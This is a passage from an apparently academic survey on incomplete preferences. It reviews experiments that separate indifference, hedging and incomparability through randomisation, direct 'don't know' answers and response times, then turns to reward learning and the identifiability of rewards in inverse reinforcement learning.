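An undecided person may change her answer without wanting to randomise. Karni and Safra (2015), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, propose that randomly selected states of mind govern choices, while in Karni's (2024) model, in *Irresolute choice behavior*, random draws of signals govern them. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) explain in *Difficult Decisions* that a person in Karni's model who cannot compare two options acts on an impulse that favours one of them. She might take A+ because a lorry woke her this morning, or B because the sky is grey, so her choices look random to an observer.

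She may also have a good reason to avoid tossing a coin. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that someone who systematically randomises between incomparable options can end up losing money through a chain of decisions. If she tosses a coin over swapping A+ for B, and later over swapping B for A, she has a one-in-four chance of ending up with A, which is worse than A+. Randomising between options she finds equally good doesn't carry this risk.

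Danan's remedy is for the undecided person to select one option deliberately. For example, she could always take the quieter flat. She would then give the same answer every time and turn down every coin flip, just as someone who firmly preferred A+ would. Steady answers are therefore weak evidence that she can rank the flats.

A person with complete preferences, however, may prefer a coin flip to either option. The person described earlier, who will care only about quiet if she works at home and only about light if she works in an office, can say only that the probability of working at home lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If she values each prospect at its expected value under the least favourable of those probabilities, A is worth 3.2 (0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2), and so is B. But a coin flip between them has an expected value of 4 wherever she works, so it is worth 4 to her and she prefers it to either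 flat. Her preferences are complete because she can rank every flat and every coin flip this way.

This is hedging, and economists call such preferences convex, meaning that if two prospects are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. She still hedges when A+ replaces A, because A+ is worth 3.5 and a coin flip between A+ and B is worth 4.15. The table shows what different people might do with A+ and B.

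| Person | Repeated choices | Free coin flip | Coin flip for a small fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds A and B equally good | Always A+ | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hedges | Always A+, unless she varies them to make her own coin flip | Accepts | Accepts |
| Undecided, acts on impulse | Vary | Refuses | Refuses |
| Undecided, leaves it to a coin | Vary | Accepts | Either |
| Undecided, follows a fixed rule | Always the same flat | Refuses | Refuses |

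So a small improvement is enough to tell an indifferent person from someone who wants the coin flip. Telling hedging from incomparability is harder, and most recent experiments on mixing are attempts to do that.

### Paying for the coin

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, built their first experiment around a series of small improvements. They describe the design in the earlier working paper. Subjects compared two urns of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if they drew their chosen colour. Only the colleague who had filled one urn knew its mix. Subjects knew the mix in the other, which changed by five balls between each of the 21 questions. In each question, subjects could pick either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

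Someone who attaches a single value to the unknown urn can be indifferent in at most one question, because five more winning balls always make the known urn better. Yet 48 per cent of the subjects in the analysis left the choice to chance at least twice. In a control experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, only 10 per cent did, so carelessness about small differences is unlikely to explain the pattern.

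Raising the unknown urn's prize to €20 gave a further check. A person whose beliefs about the chance of winning run from 0.33 to 0.47 might mix when the known urn offers a 35, 40 or 45 per cent chance. With the larger prize, that range should move up to 45 to 60 per cent if she cares only about expected winnings. Subjects mixed significantly more often when the known urn offered 55 or 60 per cent. But the samples were small, with 35 people left in the original analysis and 38 in the larger-prize analysis.

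The pattern could still come from hedging, so Cettolin and Riedl added a second experiment to the published paper, measuring how much people would pay to mix. A person with complete preferences who mixes in several questions can be indifferent in only one of them. In the others she must strictly prefer the mixture, so she should be willing to pay something for it. A person who uses the coin only because she cannot rank the urns need not be. Among people who had mixed repeatedly, about half behaved consistently with incomplete preferences, about a third with a liking for randomisation, and the rest with both. Only about half of all subjects showed the original pattern, so the clear cases of incomplete preferences make up roughly a quarter of all subjects. That quarter would also include anyone who liked mixing but valued it at less than the smallest fee.

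Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, draw the opposite conclusion from people's willingness to pay to randomise. In their experiment, one player proposed how to split €20, and the other could accept, reject, or choose a probability of accepting. If the split was rejected, neither got anything. Of the second players, 86.5 per cent randomised on at least two of the possible splits. Of those, 66 per cent would pay to randomise instead of making a free yes-or-no choice. Ong and Qiu argue that an indifferent person would never pay, so payment reveals indecisiveness, in this case a conflict between money and fairness.

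They are right about the indifferent person. But in their model, the undecided player settles the conflict by judging each mixture by its worst case, as the hedger does with the flats. That rule lets her rank every mixture. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that economists have derived a leading theory of this kind both from complete preferences and as a rule for completing incomplete ones. Willingness to pay therefore rules out indifference, but it cannot show whether the person could rank the original options before she started hedging.

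### How much people mix

In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, one list of questions paired an even chance of $20 or nothing with a sure amount that rose from row to row. In each row, subjects entered a number from 0 to 10, which set the probability of getting each option. Someone who maximises expected utility should randomise between the options in one row at most.

Of the 148 subjects in the analysis, about three-quarters mixed over a range of values in at least two of three such lists, and 21 per cent never did. On average, they mixed when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $11.90, a wide range for a gamble with an expected value of $10. When the same people had to pick one option in each row, they switched on average near the middle of their range. Nearly everyone who switched back and forth in the ordinary lists also mixed when they could, which suggests that some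 changed answers are attempts to randomise.

For 73 per cent of subjects, the range extended above $10. Someone who dislikes risk should not mix a sure $11 with a gamble that pays $10 on average, because mixing adds risk and lowers the average payment. Someone who can't decide how much risk is worth taking might mix them anyway, but complete preferences with a more complicated attitude to risk would also explain the mixing. Agranov and Ortoleva do not claim to distinguish these explanations.

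These rates are hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's control experiment, where few people mixed between sure money and known odds. One likely reason is that their experiment offered only an even coin flip and labelled it as indifference, whereas a slider with eleven positions encourages people to use the middle. Whatever the reason, the share of people who mix depends so much on how the question is asked that it cannot by itself measure how common incomparability is.

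Adeney asked what people do with a mixture after making it. Suppose someone mixing A+ and B puts 70 per cent on B, and then has to mix B with that mixture. If she was hedging, the first mixture was her favourite, so she should put all the weight on it. If her choice was noisy and the 70 per cent only reflected how often she would choose B, she should put more than half the weight on B. Adeney ran this test online with lotteries and 900 participants. Noisy choice fitted 75 to 80 per cent of the mixtures people made, and hedging fitted fewer than 15 per cent.

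The result is strong evidence against hedging but weaker evidence for noise, because about half of all possible pairs of answers fit the noisy-choice prediction, so many people would have met it by chance. The design also provides little evidence about incomparability. Adeney measured it by letting participants skip the question and take a substitute lottery they could not see, which they did 10 to 15 per cent of the time. But an undecided person might not skip, because she could reasonably prefer a mixture of two lotteries she had seen to one she had not.

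### Two shapes and three questions

Halevy and colleagues asked which answers a person could never give if her preferences were complete, even if she hedged. In each round, subjects saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. Call the bets L (left) and R (right). Subjects answered three questions on the same screen:

1. *Interval for L.* Compare L with a lottery that wins the same prize with a known chance r. Name a lower and an upper bound. Below the lower bound she gets the bet, above the upper bound she gets the lottery, and in between she gets a coin flip between them. She may set both bounds to the same number.
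2. *Interval for R.* The same question for the other bet.
3. *Mixing question.* Choose L, R or any mixture of the two.

A person with a definite belief about which shape is larger names a single number for each bet, and the two numbers add up to 1. She mixes only if both are 0.5. A hedger who judges by the worst case, and thinks each shape has a 45 to 55 per cent chance of being larger, also names a single number for each bet, 0.45. She has no reason to name an interval, because mixing a bet with a lottery of known odds doesn't protect her from anything. But she gladly mixes L and R, because an even mixture wins half the time whichever shape is larger.

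Now suppose someone reports the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets, and mixes them evenly. At a lottery with a 55 per cent chance, she has asked for a coin flip twice, once between the lottery and L and once between the lottery and R. If her preferences are complete, each coin flip must be at least as good to her as the lottery:

$$\tfrac12 L + \tfrac12(0.55) \succeq 0.55 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 R + \tfrac12(0.55) \succeq 0.55$$

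If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of the two coin flips is at least as good as the lottery. But L and R in equal parts win exactly half the time, so this mixture wins with a probability of

$$\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.55) = 0.525$$

She would have to think a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize is at least as good as a 55 per cent chance, and no one who wants the money thinks that.

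Completeness enters at the first step. Asking for the coin flip shows only that she doesn't prefer the lottery. With complete preferences, it follows that the coin flip is at least as good. An undecided person can ask for it without thinking so, and then no contradiction arises. For upper bounds u_L and u_R that may differ, Halevy and colleagues prove that complete, convex preferences require

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{u_L+u_R}{2}+\tfrac12\right) \ge \min\{u_L,u_R\}$$

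The proof needs only a weak form of transitivity and the assumption that people prefer a higher chance of winning. The more familiar hedging models are stricter and require the upper bounds to add up to at most 1. In the example, the upper bounds add up to 1.10.

The mixing question also exposes other contradictions, though that one arises without it. Suppose someone answers the mixing question by betting everything on R, yet reports an interval from 0.45 to 0.65 for R. Her interval means she has asked for a coin flip between R and a 47 per cent lottery. That coin flip wins 73.5 per cent of the time if the right shape is larger and 23.5 per cent of the time if it isn't. She could have bet three-quarters on R and a quarter on L, which would have won 75 or 25 per cent of the time. She chose R alone over this better mixture, so if her preferences were complete, she should also prefer R to the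 coin flip, yet she chose the coin flip when she could have had R.

### What the subjects did

The subjects were 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto, who each played 12 rounds. In 53 per cent of rounds, their answers fitted a single definite belief. In 41 per cent, they named at least one interval. Of the rounds with an interval, 43 per cent could not be explained by any complete and convex preferences, and 90 per cent could not be explained by the familiar hedging models.

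Subjects mixed L and R in 63 per cent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues sort these rounds by what the person reported for the two bets. The last column leaves out three check rounds with obvious answers and everyone who failed any of them.

| Answers in rounds with mixing | Interpretation | All subjects | Passed every check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 0.5 for both bets | Indifference | 32% | 36% |
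| Other answers that complete, convex preferences allow | Hedging | 38% | 38% |
| Answers they do not allow | Incomparability | 30% | 26% |

Halevy and colleagues call the last row a lower bound, because undecided people can easily give answers that complete preferences also allow. The hedging row probably contains many undecided people. The familiar hedging models explain only 10 per cent of the rounds with mixing, so treating most of that row as hedging requires assuming very permissive preferences, which nobody has independent reason to attribute to these subjects.

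Errors could push the last row the other way, because one slip on a slider can put a round there. Halevy and colleagues tested for confusion, mistakes and fatigue, and conclude that these do not drive their results. Subjects whose answers ruled out complete preferences took longer over their sliders (a median of 39.6 seconds against 34.6), so they weren't simply rushing. The inequality for the intervals also failed by a wide margin, 0.14 on average, but most failures came from the mixing question, where that margin doesn't apply. Of all subjects, 19 per cent broke the conditions in five or more rounds, but only 8 per cent of those who passed every check did so in the remaining nine rounds, so some of the 30 per cent may still be due to confusion.

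Regret explains the data less well. A person who minimises her largest possible regret would name intervals, but only fairly narrow ones, and 73 per cent of the intervals broke the conditions this theory imposes. Bewley's model, with a coin flip in place of the status quo, does better. If a person's beliefs about the left shape run from a to b, her beliefs about the right one run from 1 − b to 1 − a, so her four bounds should average 0.5 however wide her intervals are. In 51 per cent of the rounds with an interval, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. The familiar hedging models predict a lower average when the intervals are wider. A person could also get an average of 0.5 by placing her sliders symmetrically, so this result is suggestive at best.

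The best evidence that the method detects a real difference comes from two pairs of shapes with almost identical areas. One pair were squares, which people can compare by the length of one side. The other pair were rectangles, which differed in both height and width. Subjects found the larger shape about equally often, in 58 per cent of rounds with squares and 55 per cent with rectangles. But they reported exactly 0.5 for both bets in half of the rounds with squares and only 18 per cent with rectangles, and they named intervals in 32 per cent of the rounds with squares and 54 per cent with rectangles. Their choices of shape alone would have made the two pairs look equally hard to compare, but their answers to the three questions show that they treated the squares more like a tie and the rectangles more like a pair they couldn't rank.

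Even so, a subject with a ruler could have worked out which shape was larger whenever she could see the pair. The incomparability in this experiment comes from missing facts, whereas someone torn between quiet and light may have all the facts. An experimenter could adapt the method to such a person if she judges a coin flip by its average scores. The experimenter would offer her flats that score the same on quiet and light, such as (4,4), rather than lotteries, and ask which of them she would take instead of A and which instead of B.

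If she weighs quiet and light equally and finds A and B equally good, she names 4 for both. The hedger who considers weights from 0.3 to 0.7 names 3.2 for both. An undecided person with the same range of weights names the interval from 3.2 to 4.8 for both. By the earlier argument, if her preferences were complete and convex, she would have to judge that a prospect averaging 4.4 on each score is at least as good as a flat scoring 4.8 on each.

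## Asking people directly and timing their answers

In the experiments so far, researchers infer what a person thinks of A = (6,2) and B = (2,6) from what she picks, refuses or pays for. Asking her would be simpler, but economists distrust that approach because she has no incentive to answer carefully. Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly but gave them a reason to think about their answers.

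### Four possible answers

Each gamble's payoff depended on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, was a verb. The gamble (14,2) paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants compared 25 gambles with (9,11) and the same 25 with (14,2). For each pair, they could rank either gamble above the other, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them. In a separate part of the experiment, they answered the same 50 questions but had to rank one gamble above the other. The main analysis covers 639 people, and further treatments bring the total to over 1,300.

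In the part with four answers, an algorithm used each person's answers to estimate what she would want in a question she had never seen, and paid her based on that estimate rather than simply giving her a gamble she had ranked first. It ignored every "don't know". People therefore had a reason to rank a pair when they could, because this made the estimate more accurate, and to say "don't know" when they couldn't, because a made-up ranking could make it less accurate.

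| Answer | Compared with (9,11) | Compared with (14,2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gamble above the other | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| Exactly the same | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Don't know | 2.1% | 3.3% |

Thirty-nine per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once. These participants gave that answer for 3.3 of the 50 pairs on average, and nobody gave it for more than 17. People said "exactly the same" more often than "don't know", although Mandler's argument implies that exact ties should be very rare. Some people who said "exactly the same" may have meant only that the difference was too small to matter.

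The share of people who say they are undecided depends heavily on what happens when they say so. Nielsen and Rigotti recount two experiments from the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", and about 10 per cent of subjects showed indecision. In a 2015 study by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, people could say they were unsure about a choice but still had to make it, and 87 per cent did so at least once.

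### Do people use the two answers differently?

When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, the equivalent of comparing A with its duplicate A′, 93 per cent said "exactly the same" and fewer than 1 per cent said "don't know".

Pairs that people ought to call "don't know" are harder to find. The researchers tried to create some by hiding information from 200 new participants. They replaced some payments with symbols, written here as x and y, that stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20.

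| Pair | One above the other | Exactly the same | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (14,x) and (14,x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| (14,x) and (8,x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| (14,x) and (14,y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Two gambles with payments written as tangled formulas | 39–46% | 6–11% | 48–51% |

Nearly all participants handled the first two pairs correctly, so they evidently did not say "don't know" whenever they saw a symbol. In this treatment, 76 per cent gave that answer at least once. This shows that most people are willing to use it, but not that the kind of incomparability in the flats example is nearly twice as common when options are complex. These participants lacked facts or hadn't done the arithmetic, whereas the person choosing a flat knows both scores. The third pair is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks x and y are equally likely to be larger can reasonably call the gambles equal, while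 someone unwilling to guess at the amounts cannot rank them.

In the main experiment, people answered "don't know" for pairs of gambles that were further apart, on average, than the pairs they called "exactly the same". When one gamble was (9,11), the average distance between the two, measured in dollars on a plot of their payments, was 4.7 for "exactly the same" and 6.3 for "don't know". When one gamble was (14,2), the averages were 6.0 and 9.2. This fits the flats example, in which she can rank two quiet flats but cannot rank a quiet one against a light one.

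Nielsen and Rigotti also checked the answers for consistency. If a person cannot rank a gamble against (9,11), she should not rank (9,11) above another gamble that pays more than the first whatever the word turns out to be. When people strictly ranked such better gambles against (9,11), 87 per cent of the rankings were consistent with this rule. The figure was 89 per cent when they had called the first gamble exactly the same as (9,11), so this check cannot tell the two answers apart. The small-improvement test could, but it depends on the "don't know" answers, and the published figures count only strict rankings.

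### Could people gain by lying?

Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme is not incentive compatible, meaning that honest answers are not always in a participant's interest. They add that participants cannot teach the algorithm to randomise, so a person who would prefer a coin flip cannot get one.

Nielsen and Rigotti used two algorithms, and both are open to the first objection. One kept a set of gambles that the participant supposedly preferred to the reference gamble, starting with ten random ones. Whenever she ranked a gamble above the reference, the algorithm replaced one member of the set with an improved version of that gamble. She might later receive a gamble from this set. If she imagined that the original ten were very good, she could keep them from being replaced by hiding her preferences.

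The other algorithm estimated how much she disliked risk, then used the estimate to choose between (14,2) and (9,5) for her. It assumed everyone's utility follows the same standard formula, so honest answers from someone who did not fit the formula could push the estimate the wrong way. It would also choose between the two gambles even if she could not rank them.

People said "don't know" in 2.6 per cent of comparisons under one algorithm and 2.7 per cent under the other. If many people had been gaming the algorithms, two such different schemes should have produced different answers. But the similarity also suggests that the incentives had little effect of any kind, in which case the answers are about as trustworthy as those to a careful survey. Among those who never said "don't know", 91 per cent explained that they had always preferred one gamble, and only about 1 per cent mentioned distrusting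 the algorithm. When Nielsen and Rigotti showed a further 166 people how the second algorithm worked, 31 per cent said "don't know" at least once, compared with 41 per cent of those who could choose whether to read about it (p = 0.071). They think the details scared off or confused some people.

The objection about randomising applies most to gambles that do well in opposite cases, such as (14,2) and (5,19). A fair coin flip between them pays $9.50 on average if the word is not a verb and $10.50 if it is, which would suit someone who wants to hedge. That person might say "don't know" because no other answer fits better, which would also explain why people used it for gambles that are far apart. However, about 300 other people compared the same gambles after learning that the chance of a verb was one-third or one-half, and 37 per cent of them still said "don't know" at least once. People who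 know the odds have no reason to hedge against unknown ones, so that kind of hedging probably explains few of the answers.

### Where the 98 per cent comes from

When people had to rank one gamble above the other, they reversed 14 per cent of the strict rankings they had given in the part with four answers. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that a person who reverses a ranking may have been unable to rank the pair all along without realising it. Ninety-five per cent of participants reversed at least one ranking, and 98 per cent either did so or said "don't know", which gives some sign of incomparability.

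That number is a ceiling, and carelessness alone could produce most of it. Each person gave about 45 strict rankings. If she had a 6 per cent chance of reversing each one by accident, her chance of at least one reversal would be

$$1 - 0.94^{45} \approx 0.94$$

An error rate of 6 per cent is plausible for these participants. When one gamble in a pair paid more whatever the word was, they failed to rank it first 11 per cent of the time, even though comparing those gambles requires no exchange rate.

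The pattern of reversals is better evidence than their number. More people reversed themselves on the pairs where more people said "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 for comparisons with (9,11) and 0.80 for comparisons with (14,2). Random slips would not be concentrated on those pairs, but near-ties on a single noisy scale could also produce both reversals and "don't know" answers. It would help to know whether reversals correlate as strongly with "exactly the same" answers.

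Forced choice also made people less consistent. Rankings formed a cycle in 4.0 per cent of cases under forced choice, compared with 1.7 per cent of strict rankings when people had four answers. The second figure rises to 3.3 per cent if it includes contradictions involving "exactly the same". Of the forced-choice cycles, 29 per cent involved a pair that the person had called equal or unranked when allowed to, modestly more than the 22 per cent of consistent cases that did. Separating "equal" from "unranked" would be more useful, because indifference cannot explain a cycle that includes a firm ranking.

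### What "don't know" might mean

Suppose she says she doesn't know how she ranks A+ = (7,2) and B. She may lack a fact, such as whether she will be working at home next year, or she may have a ranking she hasn't yet discovered. If she has all the facts and no ranking to discover, the flats may be incomparable for her, "better" may be vague, as Broome would say, or the flats may be on a par, as Chang would say. These explanations predict different later answers.

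| Reading | After she gets more facts | After she thinks for longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing fact | She ranks the flats | Still "don't know" |
| Undiscovered ranking | Perhaps a ranking, if the facts prompt her to notice it | She finds the ranking and keeps to it |
| Incomparability | Still "don't know" | Still "don't know", unless she adopts an exchange rate |
| Vagueness | Still "don't know" | Still "don't know", unless she decides more exactly what she means by "better" |
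| Parity | No ranking | More confident that neither is better and that they are not equal |

Further questions might separate the last three readings. If "better" is vague, she could agree that either one flat is better or the two are equal, but deny that anything settles which is true. If the flats are on a par, she should reject that statement but still say that they can be compared. If they are incomparable, she should reject the statement and deny that they can be compared. Few participants are likely to answer such questions reliably, and a system meant to help her mainly has to determine whether more facts or time would let her rank the flats.

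The experiment gives some evidence on whether people say "don't know" because they are unsure of the facts. People who were unsure of the odds were only slightly more likely to say it at least once than people who were sure of them (43 versus 36 per cent, p = 0.075). Telling people the odds barely changed the share who ever said it. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes, here from not knowing how much risk is worth taking.

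The four-answer questions were not repeated after a pause for thought, so the data cannot show whether "don't know" answers would have become less common. In the experiments with paid tasks and gift cards, preferences became more definite with experience, but people could have been either discovering a ranking they already had or making one up. An experimenter might find out which by asking some people to think about quiet first and others to think about light first. A ranking people already had should be the same whichever they considered first, but one they made up might depend on the order.

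### Slow answers

People take longer over difficult choices, so researchers might hope that the time she takes will show why she finds one difficult. The usual way to connect choices and times is the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a, and then picks the corresponding option. On average, the evidence moves towards the better option at a speed r, the difference in utility. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas for the probability of choosing the first option and the expected time T:

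$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

At r = 0, the expected time is a², its maximum. With a = 1, choosing between two options of equal utility takes 1 unit of time. A utility difference of 1 reduces this to 0.76 units, and a difference of 3 reduces it to 0.33. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. As expected, *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found that people took longest to choose where its fitted model predicted they would be indifferent.

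An undecided person would be slow too. While she thinks about quiet, the evidence favours A, and while she thinks about light, it favours B. If she divides her time evenly between them, the average drift is zero, as it is for someone who finds the flats equally good. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the first state conflict and the second indifference, and in their simulations a system learns faster when people can report either one. A model with a single drift cannot distinguish strong reasons on both sides from no reasons on either side, because the drift is zero in both cases.

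The timing data do not separate indifference from incomparability either. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people took 8.8 seconds on average to give a strict ranking, 9.7 to say "exactly the same" and 10.5 to say "don't know". Neither of the slower answers differed from strict rankings at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.147 and p = 0.076). Nielsen and Rigotti do not test the two against each other, but the gap between them is 0.8 seconds, less than half the 1.7-second gap between "don't know" and strict rankings, which narrowly missed significance. When people had to choose from pairs on which they had said "don't know", they took 7.7 seconds, against 7.6 for pairs they had ranked. At most, the times are evidence against the idea that people said "don't know" to avoid thinking, since they would then have said it quickly.

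Halevy and colleagues found a larger difference in time between the squares and the rectangles that people judged about equally accurately, with medians of 38.7 seconds for the squares and 48.4 seconds for the rectangles. The extra time could be another sign that people couldn't rank the rectangles, but the intervals they named for them also took more adjusting of sliders, and rectangles have more sides to compare. The drift-diffusion model could also produce slower answers with equal accuracy if people were more cautious about rectangles. Equal accuracy fixes the product ar, which makes the expected time proportional to a², so a barrier a that was 12 per cent higher would account for the difference.

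Times become more informative when combined with a small improvement. In the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, the utility difference between two options equals the average choice, scored +1 for one option and −1 for the other, divided by the average time. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds a more general method on this ratio. On a single scale, the differences have to add up:

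$$r(A{+},B) = r(A{+},A) + r(A,B)$$

The last term is zero for someone who finds A and B equally good, so she should choose A+ over B as quickly and reliably as she chooses A+ over A. The undecided person chooses A+ over A quickly but is slow and inconsistent on the other two pairs, so her differences are not additive.

Uneven attention can produce similar inconsistencies in choices, however. In Xing (2026), *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, each pair has its own attention multiplier β, and the log-odds of choosing one option over the other are

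$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value the person would see if she considered everything relevant, and η is any habit or bias towards one option. If she hardly examines A+ and B, β is close to zero, and she may choose each half the time even though A+ is much better by her own standards. Xing distinguishes comparisons like this, where the difference is hidden, from those that are hard because the options are close. The model leaves out incomparability, which would be another reason for an even split.

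Response times might help here, because someone who barely looked would probably answer quickly, while someone torn between quiet and light would probably take longer. In one of Xing's case studies, on perceptual comparisons, response times carried information about the size of a difference that the choices alone did not. But the sensitivity of choices to differences varied sixfold between people, so an analyst should compare each person's answers with their answers to other questions.

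### Response times in reward learning

Researchers in reward learning mostly use response times to measure how strong a preference is. Strength is hard to estimate from choices alone once one option is clearly better. With a = 1, a person picks the better option 98.2 per cent of the time when the difference is 2, and 99.8 per cent of the time when it is 3. Telling these rates apart would take hundreds of choices, but the expected response times, 0.48 and 0.33, differ by nearly a third. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward functions, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes the growth polynomial. They build on a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, whose algorithm selected the questions, and extend the approach to data already collected.

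*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the exact relation between response time and preference strength. It ranks an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then fits utilities so that faster answers correspond to larger differences. Answers are compared only within groups, such as those from one annotator, so that a slow annotator doesn't seem to have weak preferences. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

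This method would give wrong results for the undecided person. Suppose she picks A+ over A in two seconds, and A+ over B in nine. The method infers that A+ is far above A and only slightly above B, which puts B well above A. It would predict a quick choice of B over A, but she would choose slowly because she cannot rank them. With enough comparisons, an analyst might notice the conflict, but the method treats every slow answer as a weak preference.

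Other methods use response times to handle differences between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model learning from examples in its prompt cannot always adapt to a new person's rewards from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use response times to recover the average preference of a group of anonymous people, even when each person makes only one choice. They tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the average of the individual estimates, it reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. Their method assumes that everyone in the group has the same barrier a. They note that the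 standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times.

The same method could apply to one undecided person whose weight on quiet varies from day to day. If each day's choice follows the drift-diffusion model with that day's weight, the method recovers her average weight and therefore an average utility for each flat. A more accurate average would give the robot in Benavoli and colleagues' game even less reason to consult her.

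## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover from demonstrations

In the experiments so far, somebody chose the questions, but inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a record of what a person does anyway. Suppose she rents by the month and looks for a new flat at the end of each month. An observer records which listings she opens, which viewings she books and where she signs. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that would make this behaviour sensible.

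### From behaviour to reward

The algorithm first needs a description of the environment. This consists of the states she can be in (where she lives and what is on offer), the actions open to her, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A reward function R gives a number to every step from a state s, through an action a, to a new state s′. A policy is a rule for acting in every state, and its return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

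$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how reward leads to action. The simplest is that she follows a policy with the highest possible return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality instead. A common version is Boltzmann rationality:

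$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses actions with high returns. At β = 0 she acts at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the best action. With two actions and β = 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns. The algorithm picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

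### What stays hidden when preferences are complete

Even a perfect record of behaviour leaves the reward uncertain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a reward that is the same at every step explains any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave each kind of behaviour the same.

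| Change to the reward | Hidden if she acts optimally | Hidden if she is Boltzmann-rational with known β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential shaping: a bonus now that later charges cancel | Yes | Yes |
| S′-redistribution: different rewards for the possible results of one action, with the same average | Yes | Yes |
| Positive scaling: every reward doubles | Yes | No |
| Other optimality-preserving changes: the best actions stay best, but by a different margin | Yes | No |
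| Masking: any change to steps she can never reach | Yes | Yes |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. If γ is 0.9 per month and Φ is 10 for living in B = (2,6) and 0 elsewhere, a person gets 9 extra points for moving into B, loses 1 point for each month she stays, and loses 10 when she leaves. After discounting, these amounts cancel however long she stays, so no observer can tell from her choices whether she enjoys moving into B and slightly dislikes living there.

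Noise removes some of the ambiguity, because how often the demonstrator makes mistakes indicates how much better one action is than another, but Cao and colleagues show that much ambiguity remains. If the reward depends only on the state and action, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknown rewards. The demonstrator's policy gives only 30 independent probabilities, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

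Skalse and colleagues show that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can matter a great deal in a new one. Suppose her agency assigns applicants to A = (6,2) or B at random, and she always applies. Rewards of 4 for each flat would explain her choice, but so would 7 for A and 1 for B, because both average 4. If she can choose between the flats next year, the first reward function implies that she is indifferent and the second that she strongly prefers A.

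An agent that always takes A may still be indifferent between A and B, so Skalse and colleagues analyse an optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. An observer can then infer indifference from the agent's behaviour, but only if the agent never varies its choices for another reason.

When an algorithm reports all the reward functions consistent with a person's recorded choices, each function is a complete ranking that might be hers, and the observer doesn't know which is right. This output can look like a set of utilities that represents incomplete preferences. In that case, the utilities describe her preferences together, and no further observation would single one out.

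### Why one policy is not enough

Suppose a person choosing a flat cares about quiet and light. To allow for incomplete preferences, we can give each its own reward function. The return of a policy is then a pair of numbers, such as the expected quiet and expected light of the flat she ends up in. A policy is undominated, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy does at least as well on both and better on one. If she cannot trade quiet against light, she may follow any undominated policy.

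Someone with complete preferences could also have followed the same policy. If one policy returns x and another returns y, she can choose between them at the start with a fair coin, which makes her expected return the midpoint of x and y. A biased coin can give any other point between them. The achievable expected returns therefore form a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that in a finite environment with discounting, this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and that deterministic policies achieve its corners.

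Now take an undominated return x. No achievable point is better than x on both scores, so the achievable set doesn't overlap the region above and to the right of x. Both are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. This line passes through x and cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the region of better points. It therefore consists of the points where some weighted sum

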